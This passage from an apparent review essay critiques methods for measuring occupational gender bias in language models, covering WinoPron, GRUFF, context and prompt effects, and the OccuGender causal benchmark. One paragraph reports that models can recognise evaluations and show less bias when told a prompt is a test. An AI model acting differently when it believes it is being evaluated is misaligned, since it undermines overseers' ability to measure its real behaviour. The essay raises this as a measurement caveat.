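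3. Look for other pronouns with which the model fails on the same pair. If it picks the worker too often, count a positive bias between that pronoun and the occupation. If it picks the other person too often, count a negative bias.
4. Divide the number of biased results for each pronoun by the number of templates that passed the first two steps.

Suppose a model links "his qualifications" to the counselor and "his insurance" to the patient, but links both "her qualifications" and "her insurance" to the patient. The success with "his" shows that the model can solve the pair, so the failure with "her" counts as a negative bias between "her" and "counselor". A model that picks the patient every time, whatever the pronoun, never solves the pair, so its errors do not count as this kind of bias.

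A model can pass the second step by guessing. Random guesses get both sentences right 25% of the time, so with four pronouns the model will succeed at least once on 1 - 0.75⁴ = 68% of the pairs. Its later failures would then look like bias. SpanBERT-base did better than chance, answering 50% of the templates correctly with all four pronouns, when random guessing would give about 6%. But some of its successes may still be lucky, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that it is more biased than the more accurate SpanBERT-large.

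The procedure also can't distinguish a failure caused by the occupation from one caused by wording that favours one pronoun, because each occupation has only one pair of templates per case. If "qualifications" is a more natural word after "his" than after "her", the model may fail with "her" for that reason, and it might fail the same way with a dentist in the counselor's place.

The results for painters suggest that some of these failures don't come from gender stereotypes. SpanBERT-large linked both "he" and "she" to the painter too often, and both "his" and "her" to the practitioner. An association between painters and men would not explain the result for "she". The sentences may make the worker the easier choice for pronouns of either gender. The result for secretaries looks more like a stereotype, because it holds for all three forms of "he" in three pairs of sentences.

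Few occupations show such consistency. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues compared the lists of biased occupations using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of occupations on both lists by the number on either. Between the two sizes of SpanBERT, the index was 0.10 to 0.18 for the forms of "she" and 0.12 to 0.14 for the forms of "he". Two lists of 10 occupations drawn at random from 60 would score about 0.09. Within SpanBERT-large, the lists for "she" and object "her" had no occupations in common, while those for "she" and possessive "her" scored 0.29.

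The conclusion that each grammatical case has its own biases rests on the low overlap between the lists for different cases. But each case also has its own sentences, so the low overlap could come from the wording instead. Comparing two sets of subject-pronoun templates for every job would show how much the lists change when the wording changes but the case doesn't.

### Harder sentences and newer models

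Even a score that accounts for direction can rise when a sentence becomes harder to understand. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added typical learner errors to WinoBias sentences, with the same errors in the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. They tested five open models and asked every question with the options in both orders.

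When about 30% of the words contained errors, the accuracy gap between the two versions grew in all five models. It rose from 29.2 to 34.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.7 to 12.2 in Qwen2.5 32B. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on stereotypes in the anti-stereotypical sentences. That reliance can increase without a stronger association between jobs and pronouns. If the errors make the sentence's other cues less useful, an association of the same strength will determine more answers.

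Some sources of error matter less in newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of the answer options has much less effect on frontier models such as GPT-5.2, and almost none on models that reason before answering. A model unaffected by option order could still favour the nearer noun within a sentence.

A model can also score lower because it fails to follow the instruction. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compares six open models with versions trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Across six pronoun datasets, including WinoPron, accuracy rose by an average of 31% relative to the original models. Part of the gain came from better instruction-following, and incomplete answers nearly disappeared. Yet some of the written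 reasoning explicitly relied on gender stereotypes, so a model can improve at the task and still use stereotypes.

### Giving each error its own answer

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) introduced a test in which the text states a person's pronoun and the model has to use it again later, sometimes after sentences about someone else with a different pronoun. Trinley and colleagues used this design so that different causes of error would lead to different answers. In one example, a technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" matches the stereotype of a technician.

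This is more informative than a right-or-wrong score, but the model could also be choosing "he" by default. Testing a job stereotyped as female would help separate these explanations, because the stereotype would then predict "she".

Trinley and colleagues also copied parts of a model's internal state from one text to another to see which parts changed the pronoun. They found evidence of all three influences, and a combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. The tendency to repeat the latest pronoun was fairly distinct, but the internal states for remembering a person's pronoun and for following the stereotype overlapped. Ability and bias may therefore be hard to separate even by examining the model's internal state.

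### When the noun states the gender

German gives the model more gender cues, because the article and the job title usually agree with the worker's gender, as in "der Tierarzt" (male vet) and "die Tierärztin" (female vet). *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) introduces a German version of the test with 240 task templates, one for each of 60 occupations in each of four grammatical cases. Without any introductory text, the seven models tested almost always chose "er" ("he") for masculine nouns and "sie" ("she") for feminine ones.

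The models did much worse when the text also described another person, and most of their errors repeated that person's pronoun. Across all tests with an introduction, they were right 66.5% of the time for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", a difference that was not statistically significant. Mewes and colleagues suggest that the extra grammatical cues reduce stereotyping. But the test measures whether a stereotype can override a gender the text has already stated. German models could have equally strong associations that appear only when the text doesn't state the gender.

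The errors for individual jobs give little evidence of a consistent stereotype. For object pronouns, the models chose the masculine form too often for hairdressers and the feminine form too often for stockbrokers, the opposite of the usual stereotypes. The ranking of jobs in one grammatical case also did not correlate significantly with the ranking in another. As in WinoPron, each case has its own template for every job, so the rankings may differ because of the sentences rather than the grammar.

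## How surrounding text and instructions change the pronoun

When the German models made errors, they mostly repeated a pronoun that referred to someone else. That test had a right answer because the text had already given the worker's gender. Kumar and colleagues tested whether another person's pronoun also affects a model's choice when the text doesn't give the gender of the person in question, leaving stereotype as one of the few cues.

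### One sentence before the test sentence

The experiment used the 360 WinoPron templates, with each pronoun replaced by a blank that models filled with either a masculine or a feminine pronoun. In "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", the blank refers to the mechanic. Only the text before this sentence changed during the experiment.

| Setting | Text before the test sentence |
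|---|---|
| No context | none |
| Female pronoun | the matching sentence about the customer, with "her" |
| Male pronoun | the same sentence with "his" |
| Unrelated, first version | "The sky is blue." |
| Unrelated, second version | "North is south." |

In the second setting, for example, the mechanic first tells the customer that "her car would be ready in the morning". The customer's gender is unrelated to the mechanic's, so it should not affect the answer.

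Adding a sentence with a gendered pronoun for another person affected the answer in all five models: gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A female pronoun for the other person made a feminine answer more likely. A male pronoun made it slightly less likely in most models and much less likely in gpt-oss-20b. The female pronoun may have had the larger effect because three of the models already favored male answers, which left less room for a shift in that direction. Unrelated sentences also changed the answers, but usually by less. The exception was Llama, where they changed the answers at least as much on average.

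Kumar and colleagues then compared the answers with published ratings in which people judged how female each role is. They could match 279 of the 360 templates to a rating. Without context, roles rated as more female received feminine pronouns more often in every model except Gemma. After a sentence with a gendered pronoun, only one of the ten correlations (five models, two pronouns) was still significant. It was Llama's after a masculine pronoun, and it was weaker than without context.

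This is less damaging to claims about occupations than it first appears, for two reasons. Half of the templates ask about the other person, such as the customer, so half of the roles are not occupations. The models also often misidentify whom the blank refers to. When Kumar and colleagues gave them the two people as options, they chose correctly only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that takes the blank to mean the customer is consistent when it writes "she" after "her car". Such a misreading would also weaken the correlation with stereotypes, because the stereotype rating is for the mechanic.

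### The order of the options

The ratings predicted the answers poorly even without context. Kumar and colleagues measured how informative each feature of the prompt was using mutual information, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the answer. Without context, the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns was often more informative than the stereotype. When the preceding sentence contained a gendered pronoun, that pronoun became the most informative feature in most models, and the order of the options became less informative in all of them.

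Balancing the two orders, as Kumar and colleagues did, stops this effect from favouring either gender on average, but it can also hide a gender preference. A model that always picked the first option would give a feminine answer exactly half the time for every role, and so would look unbiased. A weaker tendency to pick the first option would pull the results towards an even split. Without context, gpt-oss-20b's answers were centred on an even split, which could reflect balanced associations, a strong effect of order, or both. Reporting the results for each order separately would help distinguish these explanations. All five models have fewer than 25 billion parameters, so the effect of order may differ in larger ones.

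### Does the context shift every answer in the same way?

If a preceding "she" moved every answer towards "she" by the same amount, a tester could measure the shift once and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues used the Contextuality-by-Default method to look for pairs of sentences where the effect can't be explained this simply.

Each pair has one sentence about the mechanic's pronoun and one about the customer's. In the first order, the text gives the customer's pronoun and the model chooses the mechanic's. In the second order, the roles are reversed. Counting "she" as +1 and "he" as -1, the score is

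score = |M₁ - M₂| - (|A₁ - A₂| + |B₁ - B₂|)

M is the average product of the two pronouns, which is 1 if they always match, -1 if they always differ and 0 if they are unrelated. A is the mechanic's average pronoun, B is the customer's, and the small numbers stand for the two orders. The first part of the score measures how much the link between the pronouns changes with the order. The part in brackets subtracts any change in how often each person is "she". A positive score counts as context dependence that a uniform shift can't explain.

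The invented cases below assume that the pronoun given in the text is female half the time.

| What the model does | M₁ | M₂ | Part in brackets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always writes "he" | 0 | 0 | 2 | -2 |
| always repeats the given pronoun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| repeats it for the mechanic, picks at random for the customer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This explanation treats M as an average over actual pairs of pronouns. Kumar and colleagues' printed formula instead multiplies the two pronouns' separate probabilities, so the score it defines could never be positive. They presumably calculated the score with the joint probabilities.

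Between 19% and 52% of the 180 pairs had a positive score, depending on the model.

| Model | Choice without context | Identified the right person | Pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about even | 62% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | leans male | 74% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | leans male | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | leans slightly female | 58% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | leans male | 45% | 19% |

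Kumar and colleagues conclude that in these pairs the model constructs the bias anew each time, rather than having a stable bias that the context shifts. The third invented case shows that a positive score can have a more ordinary cause. A model that repeats a pronoun in one sentence and ignores it in another gets a positive score, which is simply an interaction between the pronoun and the sentence. Misreading could also produce a positive score, because a model that always took the blank to mean the customer would reuse the customer's pronoun in one order and have no pronoun to reuse in the other. But the models that identified the right person most often also had the most positive scores, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause, though this evidence comes from only five models.

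The percentages also depend on the order in which the options are listed. A pair counts if it has a positive score with either order. In gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs had a positive score with the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did with the feminine first. The affected pairs also differed between most of the models, so a tester could not solve this by removing the problematic sentences from the dataset.

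### Two genders, compressed models and no human comparison

Kumar and colleagues did not allow the models to answer "they" because it is less informative than "she" or "he", which each imply a gender. This restriction makes the results easier to interpret, but context could have a smaller effect on a model that could write "they" for a mechanic of unknown gender.

All the models except Gemma ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about four bits. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 compressed versions, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On other kinds of bias test, compression switched up to 21% of answers between biased and unbiased while the average score stayed the same. Answers the model was uncertain about switched most often. The four compressed models might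 therefore give different results for particular sentences if run uncompressed. Compression is less likely to explain the effect of context itself, because Kumar and colleagues compared each model with itself, and the uncompressed Gemma also showed the effect.

The experiment did not include human participants. Someone who has just read about a customer called "she" might also be slightly more likely to imagine a female mechanic. The results therefore show that the models depart from a logical standard, but not that they do so more than people do.

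### When the text gives the right pronoun

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* reports human and model results on a related test, in which the text states a person's pronoun and later leaves a blank for it. Two people each filled in 99.8% of the blanks correctly, even with up to five sentences about somebody else in between. Across 37 model versions, a single such sentence with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

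With five of these sentences, Llama-2-70B was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four pronouns. MosaicBERT, a much smaller masked language model, was right 87% of the time. As the number of intervening sentences grew, left-to-right models such as Llama-2-70B increasingly repeated the other person's pronoun, which eventually accounted for almost 85% of their errors. When masked models made errors, they increasingly gave the pronoun they had predicted for the sentence without any context. That prediction reflects the model's default pronoun and the template as well as occupational stereotype, but it clearly still influenced the models' answers after the text was added.

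These models are older, but Gautam found that models trained on step-by-step reasoning examples also became less accurate when the text mentioned another person.

### Prompts that look like a bias test

The instruction in a prompt can also change the pronoun. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One of their tasks, on associations with a physical attribute such as long hair, includes all four combinations.

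| | Gender not mentioned | Gender mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is | The same, with "gendered pronoun" for "word" |
| Instruction | What word immediately comes to mind when you hear [attribute]? | The same, with "gendered pronoun" for "word" |

The other tasks had the models continue a description, choose a word from a list or choose a complete sentence. These tasks have only two or three of the four combinations because a multiple-choice question, for example, needs an instruction.

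For each pair of prompts, Gao and Kreiss measured how far the probabilities of the three pronouns moved:

distance = ½ × (|change in P(he)| + |change in P(she)| + |change in P(they)|)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If mentioning gender changes them from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they".

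The average distance was about 0.5 for most of the six models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (about 0.6 for most models) than adding an instruction, though it affected Llama 3.1 8B much less than the others.

The distance measures how much the pronoun probabilities change, so an average of 0.5 doesn't support Gao and Kreiss's interpretation that the pronoun changed in roughly half of the test cases. If the probability of "he" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other two pronouns each rise from 0.05 to 0.3, the distance is 0.5, but "he" is still the most likely pronoun. The experiment also doesn't compare the results with those for a rewording unrelated to gender or testing, which would probably change the probabilities somewhat too.

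The direction of the changes is better evidence that these particular cues matter. When prompts looked more like a bias test, "he" became less likely and "they" more likely, while the results for "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of the continuations that began with "they" later specified a gender, so "they" was not just delaying a gendered reference.

Part of the change in pronouns may come from the answer options. In the multiple-choice prompts as printed, the options are "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She" when the question doesn't mention gender. When it does, "They" replaces "She". A model that picks "They" only in the second version may be responding to the list rather than to the mention of gender. In the association task, every model generated mostly answers with no pronoun when given no instruction, so the comparison relies on the relative probabilities of words the models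 would rarely have produced.

### Do these results apply to occupations?

The main experiment used physical attributes, not occupations. Some of these attributes, such as a moustache, are good evidence of a person's gender, while a job title usually is not. The shift from "he" to "they" is also an average over all the attributes. In an occupation test, the same shift could lower the probability of "he" for both nurses and engineers without changing the difference between them.

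Gao and Kreiss also repeated two earlier bias tests with altered prompts. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the first test, in *Disclosure and Mitigation of Gender Bias in LLMs*, to reveal bias without mentioning gender or stereotypes. Gao and Kreiss added the words "while inferring the described person's gender" to the instruction, and all three bias scores fell in each of four models. They do not report whether the descriptions named any occupations.

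The second test, P-AT, asks questions such as whether women or men prefer studying a certain subject. Fields of study are similar to occupations but not the same. Putting "Gender Bias Test:" before each question lowered the score of the largest model, Flan-T5-xxl, from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions. The score of Flan-T5-large went from 0.42 to -0.10, a slight reversal. But the answers also became much less varied: their entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two answers and 0 if all are the same, fell from 0.96 to 0.35 in Flan-T5-xxl. The model may have started to give nearly the same answer for every subject, which would remove the difference between subjects without making the model neutral about gender.

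So neither replication clearly shows that test-like wording changes an occupational stereotype, although both show that it can change a published bias score.

Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested. A model could have learned only that "they" is more common in text that discusses gender bias. Newer models may also recognise the test, since Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which did not test gender, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a task about donations. A low bias score on a recognisable pronoun test is therefore weak evidence about what a current model writes when the prompt doesn't resemble a test.

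### A weak association or a strong competitor?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the models' reliance on stereotypes may be shallow, because an irrelevant pronoun easily removes the correlation. Context could weaken the association between occupations and pronouns, or the association could stay the same but be outweighed by something stronger. The invented example below shows how hard it is to distinguish these possibilities using sampled answers.

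| | Log-odds, mechanic | Log-odds, nurse | Difference | "She" in 200 answers, mechanic | "She" in 200 answers, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no context | 1.0 | -1.0 | 2.0 | 54 | 146 |
| after "she", association outweighed | -5.0 | -7.0 | 2.0 | 199 | 200 |
| after "she", association weakened | -1.0 | -1.2 | 0.2 | 146 | 154 |

In the second row, the occupation effect is as large as before, but the answers hardly show it because almost all of them are "she". In the third row, the effect is nearly gone. A correlation with stereotypes could disappear in either case. Comparing the he-she log-odds of the two jobs before and after the sentence is added would show whether the effect had shrunk or was only hidden.

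The sampling method makes the problem in the second row more likely. Kumar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the log-odds between two options, so a pronoun with a probability of 80% appears in about 94% of answers. But this probably doesn't explain all of their results, because Llama lost its correlation after a female pronoun even though gendered pronouns affected it least. When they repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences less, they found no systematic change in the settings with a gendered pronoun.

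Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the idea of competition. Trinley and colleagues predicted models' pronouns from three influences: the person's stated pronoun, the most recent pronoun and the stereotype. For Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the stereotype reduced the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.915 to 0.859, where 1 is a perfect match. So the stereotype still helped explain the model's choices when the text contained other pronouns. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving it out made almost no difference (0.970 against 0.967).

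They also switched off a single attention head in Qwen2.5-7B that helped to copy the most recent pronoun. Accuracy on 50 test texts rose from 46% to 90%, so the model had kept the information about the right person even when it gave the wrong answer. This experiment tested a stated pronoun, not a stereotype, but it shows that a more recent pronoun can override a cue without removing it from the model.

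The models probably do associate occupations with gender, but other cues in the text can outweigh that association. Four of the five models followed the stereotypes when the sentence stood alone, and Shan and colleagues found a clear split between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs in almost all of their 22 models. It is less certain how much of the association remains in a longer text, and the results for Qwen and Llama suggest that the amount differs between models.

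## Crossing every occupation with every template

A long text or a badly matched pair of short sentences can hide the effect of an occupation. If the sentence changes whenever the occupation changes, the score can't show which one affected the pronoun, a problem statisticians call confounding. Template tests usually avoid this with a crossed design, in which every occupation appears in every template.

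### When the sentence changes with the job

In the invented example of the nurse and the engineer, "drove because" raises both jobs by 0.8 compared with "said that". The real difference of 2.4 therefore becomes 3.2 if only the engineer gets "drove because" and 1.6 if only the nurse does. With both jobs in both templates, it stays at 2.4. Designs in between give results in between:

measured difference = 2.4 + 0.8 × (engineer's share of "drove because" prompts - nurse's share)

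If three quarters of the engineer's prompts and a quarter of the nurse's use "drove because", the result is 2.8. More data doesn't help, because repeating the mismatched prompts a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of 3.2.

A tester who writes a plausible sentence for each job also ties jobs to sentences, though usually less crudely than this. Rudinger and colleagues gave each occupation in Winogender its own pair of sentences, and Zhao and colleagues asked the people writing WinoBias sentences to come up with scenarios in which the two workers could plausibly interact. Both datasets therefore compare "he" with "she" more fairly than they compare one job with another.

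Crossed tests are as old as these datasets. In 2018, Lu and colleagues defined an occupation's bias over their full list of templates. An explicit argument for why crossing works came later.

### The causal argument

*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) made that argument and built a benchmark, OccuGender, on it. Its causal diagram has four parts: the stereotype (here, the occupation), the template, the gender the model predicts, and a common cause such as the intentions of the person who wrote the prompts. Arrows run from the occupation and the template to the predicted gender. In many datasets, arrows also run from the common cause to the occupation and the template.

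Those last two arrows confound the test because a writer who has a woman in mind may choose both a stereotypically female job and a sentence that suits a woman. The model then leans towards "she" partly because of the sentence, but the tester attributes the whole preference to the job. One of their examples comes from StereoSet, an earlier bias dataset, where a sentence that starts with "She" also mentions a "boys club". If the model goes on to write "herself", that is weak evidence about the stereotype being tested.

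To remove this path, the tester sets the occupation by intervention, written do(occupation). This means putting "firefighter" into the slot of whichever template comes up, instead of collecting the sentences that happen to be about firefighters. The two procedures lead to different averages:

observed: P(he | job) = sum over templates of P(he | job, template) × P(template | job)

intervention: P(he | do(job)) = sum over templates of P(he | job, template) × P(template)

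The observed average and the average under the intervention differ only in how they weight the templates. Suppose "he" and "she" are the only options, so that the invented nurse's log-odds give "he" a probability of 33% after "said that" and 52% after "drove because". If a dataset puts the nurse in "said that" nine times out of ten, the observed average is 35%. If the intervention weights the two templates equally, the average is 43%.

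Chen, Raghuram and colleagues swap these weights, printing P(template) in the observed formula and P(template | job) in the intervention formula. The slip doesn't affect OccuGender, because in a crossed design every job has the same mix of templates, so the two weights are equal. In an uncrossed dataset, the printed intervention formula would keep the confounding it is supposed to remove.

They also rate Winogender and WinoBias as free of template confounding. That rating is fair for comparisons between pronouns, but by their own definition it doesn't hold for comparisons between occupations.

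### Forty jobs and fifty templates

OccuGender has 20 female-dominated and 20 male-dominated occupations, taken from US labour statistics for 2021. Women hold 89.2% of the jobs in the average female-dominated occupation, and men hold 94.4% in the average male-dominated one. Some of the official titles were too specific, so Chen, Raghuram and colleagues merged and shortened them rather than simply taking the most extreme entries.

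The OccuGender paper describes its labels as objective, in contrast to crowd workers' judgements, but matching a short job title to a statistical category takes judgement too. OccuGender lists "vet" as 89.8% female, which is the figure for veterinary technologists and technicians in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Veterinarians are 64.2% female. The 91.3% for "nurse" is the figure for licensed practical and vocational nurses. There are six times as many registered nurses, of whom 86.7% are women, so the label is slightly too high but harmless. Some titles also have unrelated meanings. In American English "vet" can mean a former soldier, and "sewer", meaning someone who sews, is spelled the same as the drain.

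ChatGPT wrote the 50 templates. Half are direct questions, in which the model has to picture a person with the job and give the person's gender in one word. The other half are indirect, with a request for an anecdote and the opening of the answer, such as "I recently met a [JOB]", so that the next word is likely to be a pronoun.

For each prompt, the tester adds up the probabilities of the words for each gender. On direct questions, for example, "male", "man", "he" and "him" all count as male. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities. The third category, which Chen, Raghuram and colleagues call "diverse", covers "they" and "non-binary". It therefore mixes people whose gender is unknown with people who are neither men nor women. The three totals are then scaled to add up to 100%:

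male share = P(male words) / (P(male words) + P(female words) + P(other words))

If the totals were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, the shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%, and would exclude the remaining 0.80 of the probability. Using shares avoids the main fault of the pronoun gap.

### The results

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On the indirect templates, the base model Llama-2-7B gave "male" 37.0% for female-dominated jobs and 89.6% for male-dominated ones. Both groups of jobs appeared in the same 25 templates, so different sentences can't explain the 52.6-point difference.

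The table gives the male and female shares for all ten models on the indirect templates. The last two columns convert these shares to he-she log-odds. "Difference" is the distance between the two groups of jobs, and "midpoint" is the value halfway between them. A positive midpoint means "he" is favoured. The conversions are approximate because they are calculated from averaged percentages, not from the log-odds of individual prompts.

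| Model | Female-dominated jobs, male / female | Male-dominated jobs, male / female | Difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.0 / 59.2 | 89.6 / 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 26.9 / 60.6 | 81.4 / 6.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.8 / 55.3 | 87.0 / 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.6 / 86.2 | 80.8 / 11.8 | 4.0 | -0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.9 / 64.5 | 87.2 / 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
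| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.5 / 81.1 | 88.7 / 3.3 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.3 / 66.4 | 86.5 / 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 4.6 / 87.2 | 94.0 / 1.7 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.4 / 64.0 | 94.0 / 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 9.2 / 75.0 | 73.0 / 10.7 | 4.0 | -0.1 |

Every model separates the two groups strongly. Even in Llama-3-8B, which has the smallest difference, the odds of "he" over "she" are about 14 times as high for male-dominated jobs. This is some of the best evidence that occupations themselves affect the pronoun, though all ten models are small and none is recent.

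### What crossing fixes, and on which scale

Crossing occupations with templates removes the template's effect from the difference between two jobs only if the effect is the same for both, which can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the invented data, nurse and engineer differ by 2.4 in log-odds in every template, but the difference in percentage points varies. The last row adds a template that favours "he" much more strongly.

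| Template | P(he), nurse | P(he), engineer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that (effect -0.4) | 33.2% | 84.6% | 51.4 points |
| drove because (effect +0.4) | 52.5% | 92.4% | 39.9 points |
| strongly male template (effect +3.0) | 93.7% | 99.4% | 5.7 points |

When the nurse's percentage of "he" is already near 100%, the engineer's can be only slightly higher. OccuGender averages percentages, so a set of templates that all favoured "he" would make the stereotype look smaller, even if every occupation appeared in every template. The average would be correct for those templates but a poor guide to the strength of the association.

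The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between models. Instruction tuning raised Gemma-2-9B's difference in male share from 61.6 to 63.8 points but lowered its difference in log-odds from 4.4 to 4.0.

Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction, though, and the results from OccuGender's two kinds of template suggest a large one. Llama-2-7B's log-odds difference is 1.2 on the direct questions and 3.0 on the indirect templates. Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite pattern, with 6.5 on the direct questions and 4.4 on the indirect ones. Both kinds of template use the same jobs, so the size of the occupation effect depends on how the question is asked.

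Some of the direct questions may not measure a stereotype. For example, one is about the gender of "the typical [JOB]", and for a plumber the accurate answer is male. A model could give that answer because it had learned the labour statistics or because it treats every plumber as a man.

### Are male associations stronger?

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues compare the male share for male-dominated jobs with the female share for female-dominated jobs, and conclude that the models associate the first group with men more strongly than the second with women. On the direct questions, the male shares in their table range from 73.5% to 100% and the female shares from 54.1% to 86.9%. The ranges in their text are slightly different and omit the lowest male figure and the highest female figure. For Llama-2-7B on the indirect templates, the male share is 89.6% and the female share is 59.2%.

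A general preference for "he" would produce the same pattern. If a model has baseline log-odds of 1.0 in favour of "he", and its stereotypes raise them by 1.5 for male-dominated jobs and lower them by 1.5 for female-dominated ones, the log-odds are 2.5 and -0.5. The model then writes "he" for 92% of the people in male-dominated jobs but "she" for only 62% of those in female-dominated jobs, even though its stereotypes are symmetrical. Excluding "diverse" answers, the figures for Llama-2-7B are 93% and 62%.

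Crossing doesn't help here, because it gives every occupation the same templates without making those templates neutral. If the average template favours "he" by 1.0, both groups' average scores include that 1.0. Subtracting one average from the other removes it, but the claim about asymmetry depends on the averages themselves.

Two groups of jobs alone cannot settle the question, because each group is by definition equally far from the midpoint between them. The tester needs a third reference, such as jobs with an even gender split or a neutral noun, and OccuGender has neither. Bartl and colleagues included balanced jobs when they tested BERT, and found the opposite asymmetry: the female-dominated jobs were about twice as far from the balanced jobs as the male-dominated ones were.

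The choice of jobs may also contribute. The male-dominated jobs have a more uneven gender split in the real workforce than the female-dominated ones, and "vet" and "sewer" are weak examples of female-dominated jobs. Both factors would make the female association look weaker.

The pattern also disappears when the general level changes. On the indirect templates, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct have midpoints close to zero, and in both the female association is slightly stronger by the same measure. In the stories that Chen, Zhan and colleagues collected from newer models, at least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only 5. By the reasoning in the OccuGender paper, those models would have stronger female associations, but it is more likely that their general level has moved towards women.

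### Training moves the level too

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues also report that instruction tuning amplifies bias because it raises the female share for female-dominated jobs, and that this trend is less apparent for male-dominated jobs. Separating the level from the difference explains both observations. In all five model pairs in the table, instruction tuning moved the midpoint towards "she", and in four of them it also widened the difference between the groups. Both changes raise the female share for female-dominated jobs, but they move it in opposite directions for male-dominated jobs.

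Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. They crossed 15 occupations with two levels of education and had four checkpoints write 9,600 short narratives about workers of unstated gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to get a female character.

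Their statistical model works on log-odds, which makes the two kinds of effect easy to compare. Post-training as a whole shifted the log-odds by 1.1. The two extreme occupations, carpenter and secretary, differed by 7.2.

However, the design also has a confound. The base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a first-person description to continue, while they instructed the later checkpoints to write a narrative. The prompt therefore changed along with the training, just as the sentence changed along with the job for the mismatched nurse and engineer. Part of the jump to 2.31 may come from the prompt. The later checkpoints all had the same kind of prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4 from the first to the last. Running the base model's prompt on every checkpoint would show how much of the jump is due to training.

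The statistical model also gives every occupation the same shift at each stage, so it can't be used to test whether the distance between carpenters and secretaries grew or shrank. The claim that stereotypes persisted is based on the separate results for each occupation.

Instructions can have the same two effects. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues put "Imagine a world with no bias regarding gender" before five of the indirect templates. For male-dominated jobs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 73.3% male and 18.7% female to 37.8% and 36.8%. For female-dominated jobs, the split was still 11.4% male and 75.4% female, so a tester who looked only at male-dominated jobs might wrongly conclude that the instruction had removed the bias. The instruction reduced the log-odds difference between the two groups only from 3.6 to 1.9. An instruction to assume that all genders are equally represented in every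 occupation reduced it to 0.6.

### A limited set of templates

While drafting their templates, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues noticed that models often associate the active voice with men, as in "he gave me suggestions". They warn that this can override or amplify a stereotype, and recommend using many varied templates to average it out. They give no figures for the effect and don't say how they tested it. If they compared active sentences with passive ones ending in "by her", some of the effect could arise because "her" is both an object and a possessive pronoun.

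Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd template, but it can't remove a bias toward one pronoun that most of the templates share. If every sentence is active and the active voice makes "he" more likely, adding more active sentences makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Many of OccuGender's templates are similar to each other. Of the 25 direct questions, 13 begin with "picture", "imagine", "envision" or "visualize". Nearly all the indirect templates are short first-person statements about meeting, admiring or learning from somebody, followed by a sentence that starts with the pronoun. None resembles "The [occupation] slept because". The formula averages over all possible templates, but the benchmark estimates an average over only the kinds of sentence that ChatGPT wrote when shown one example of each type.

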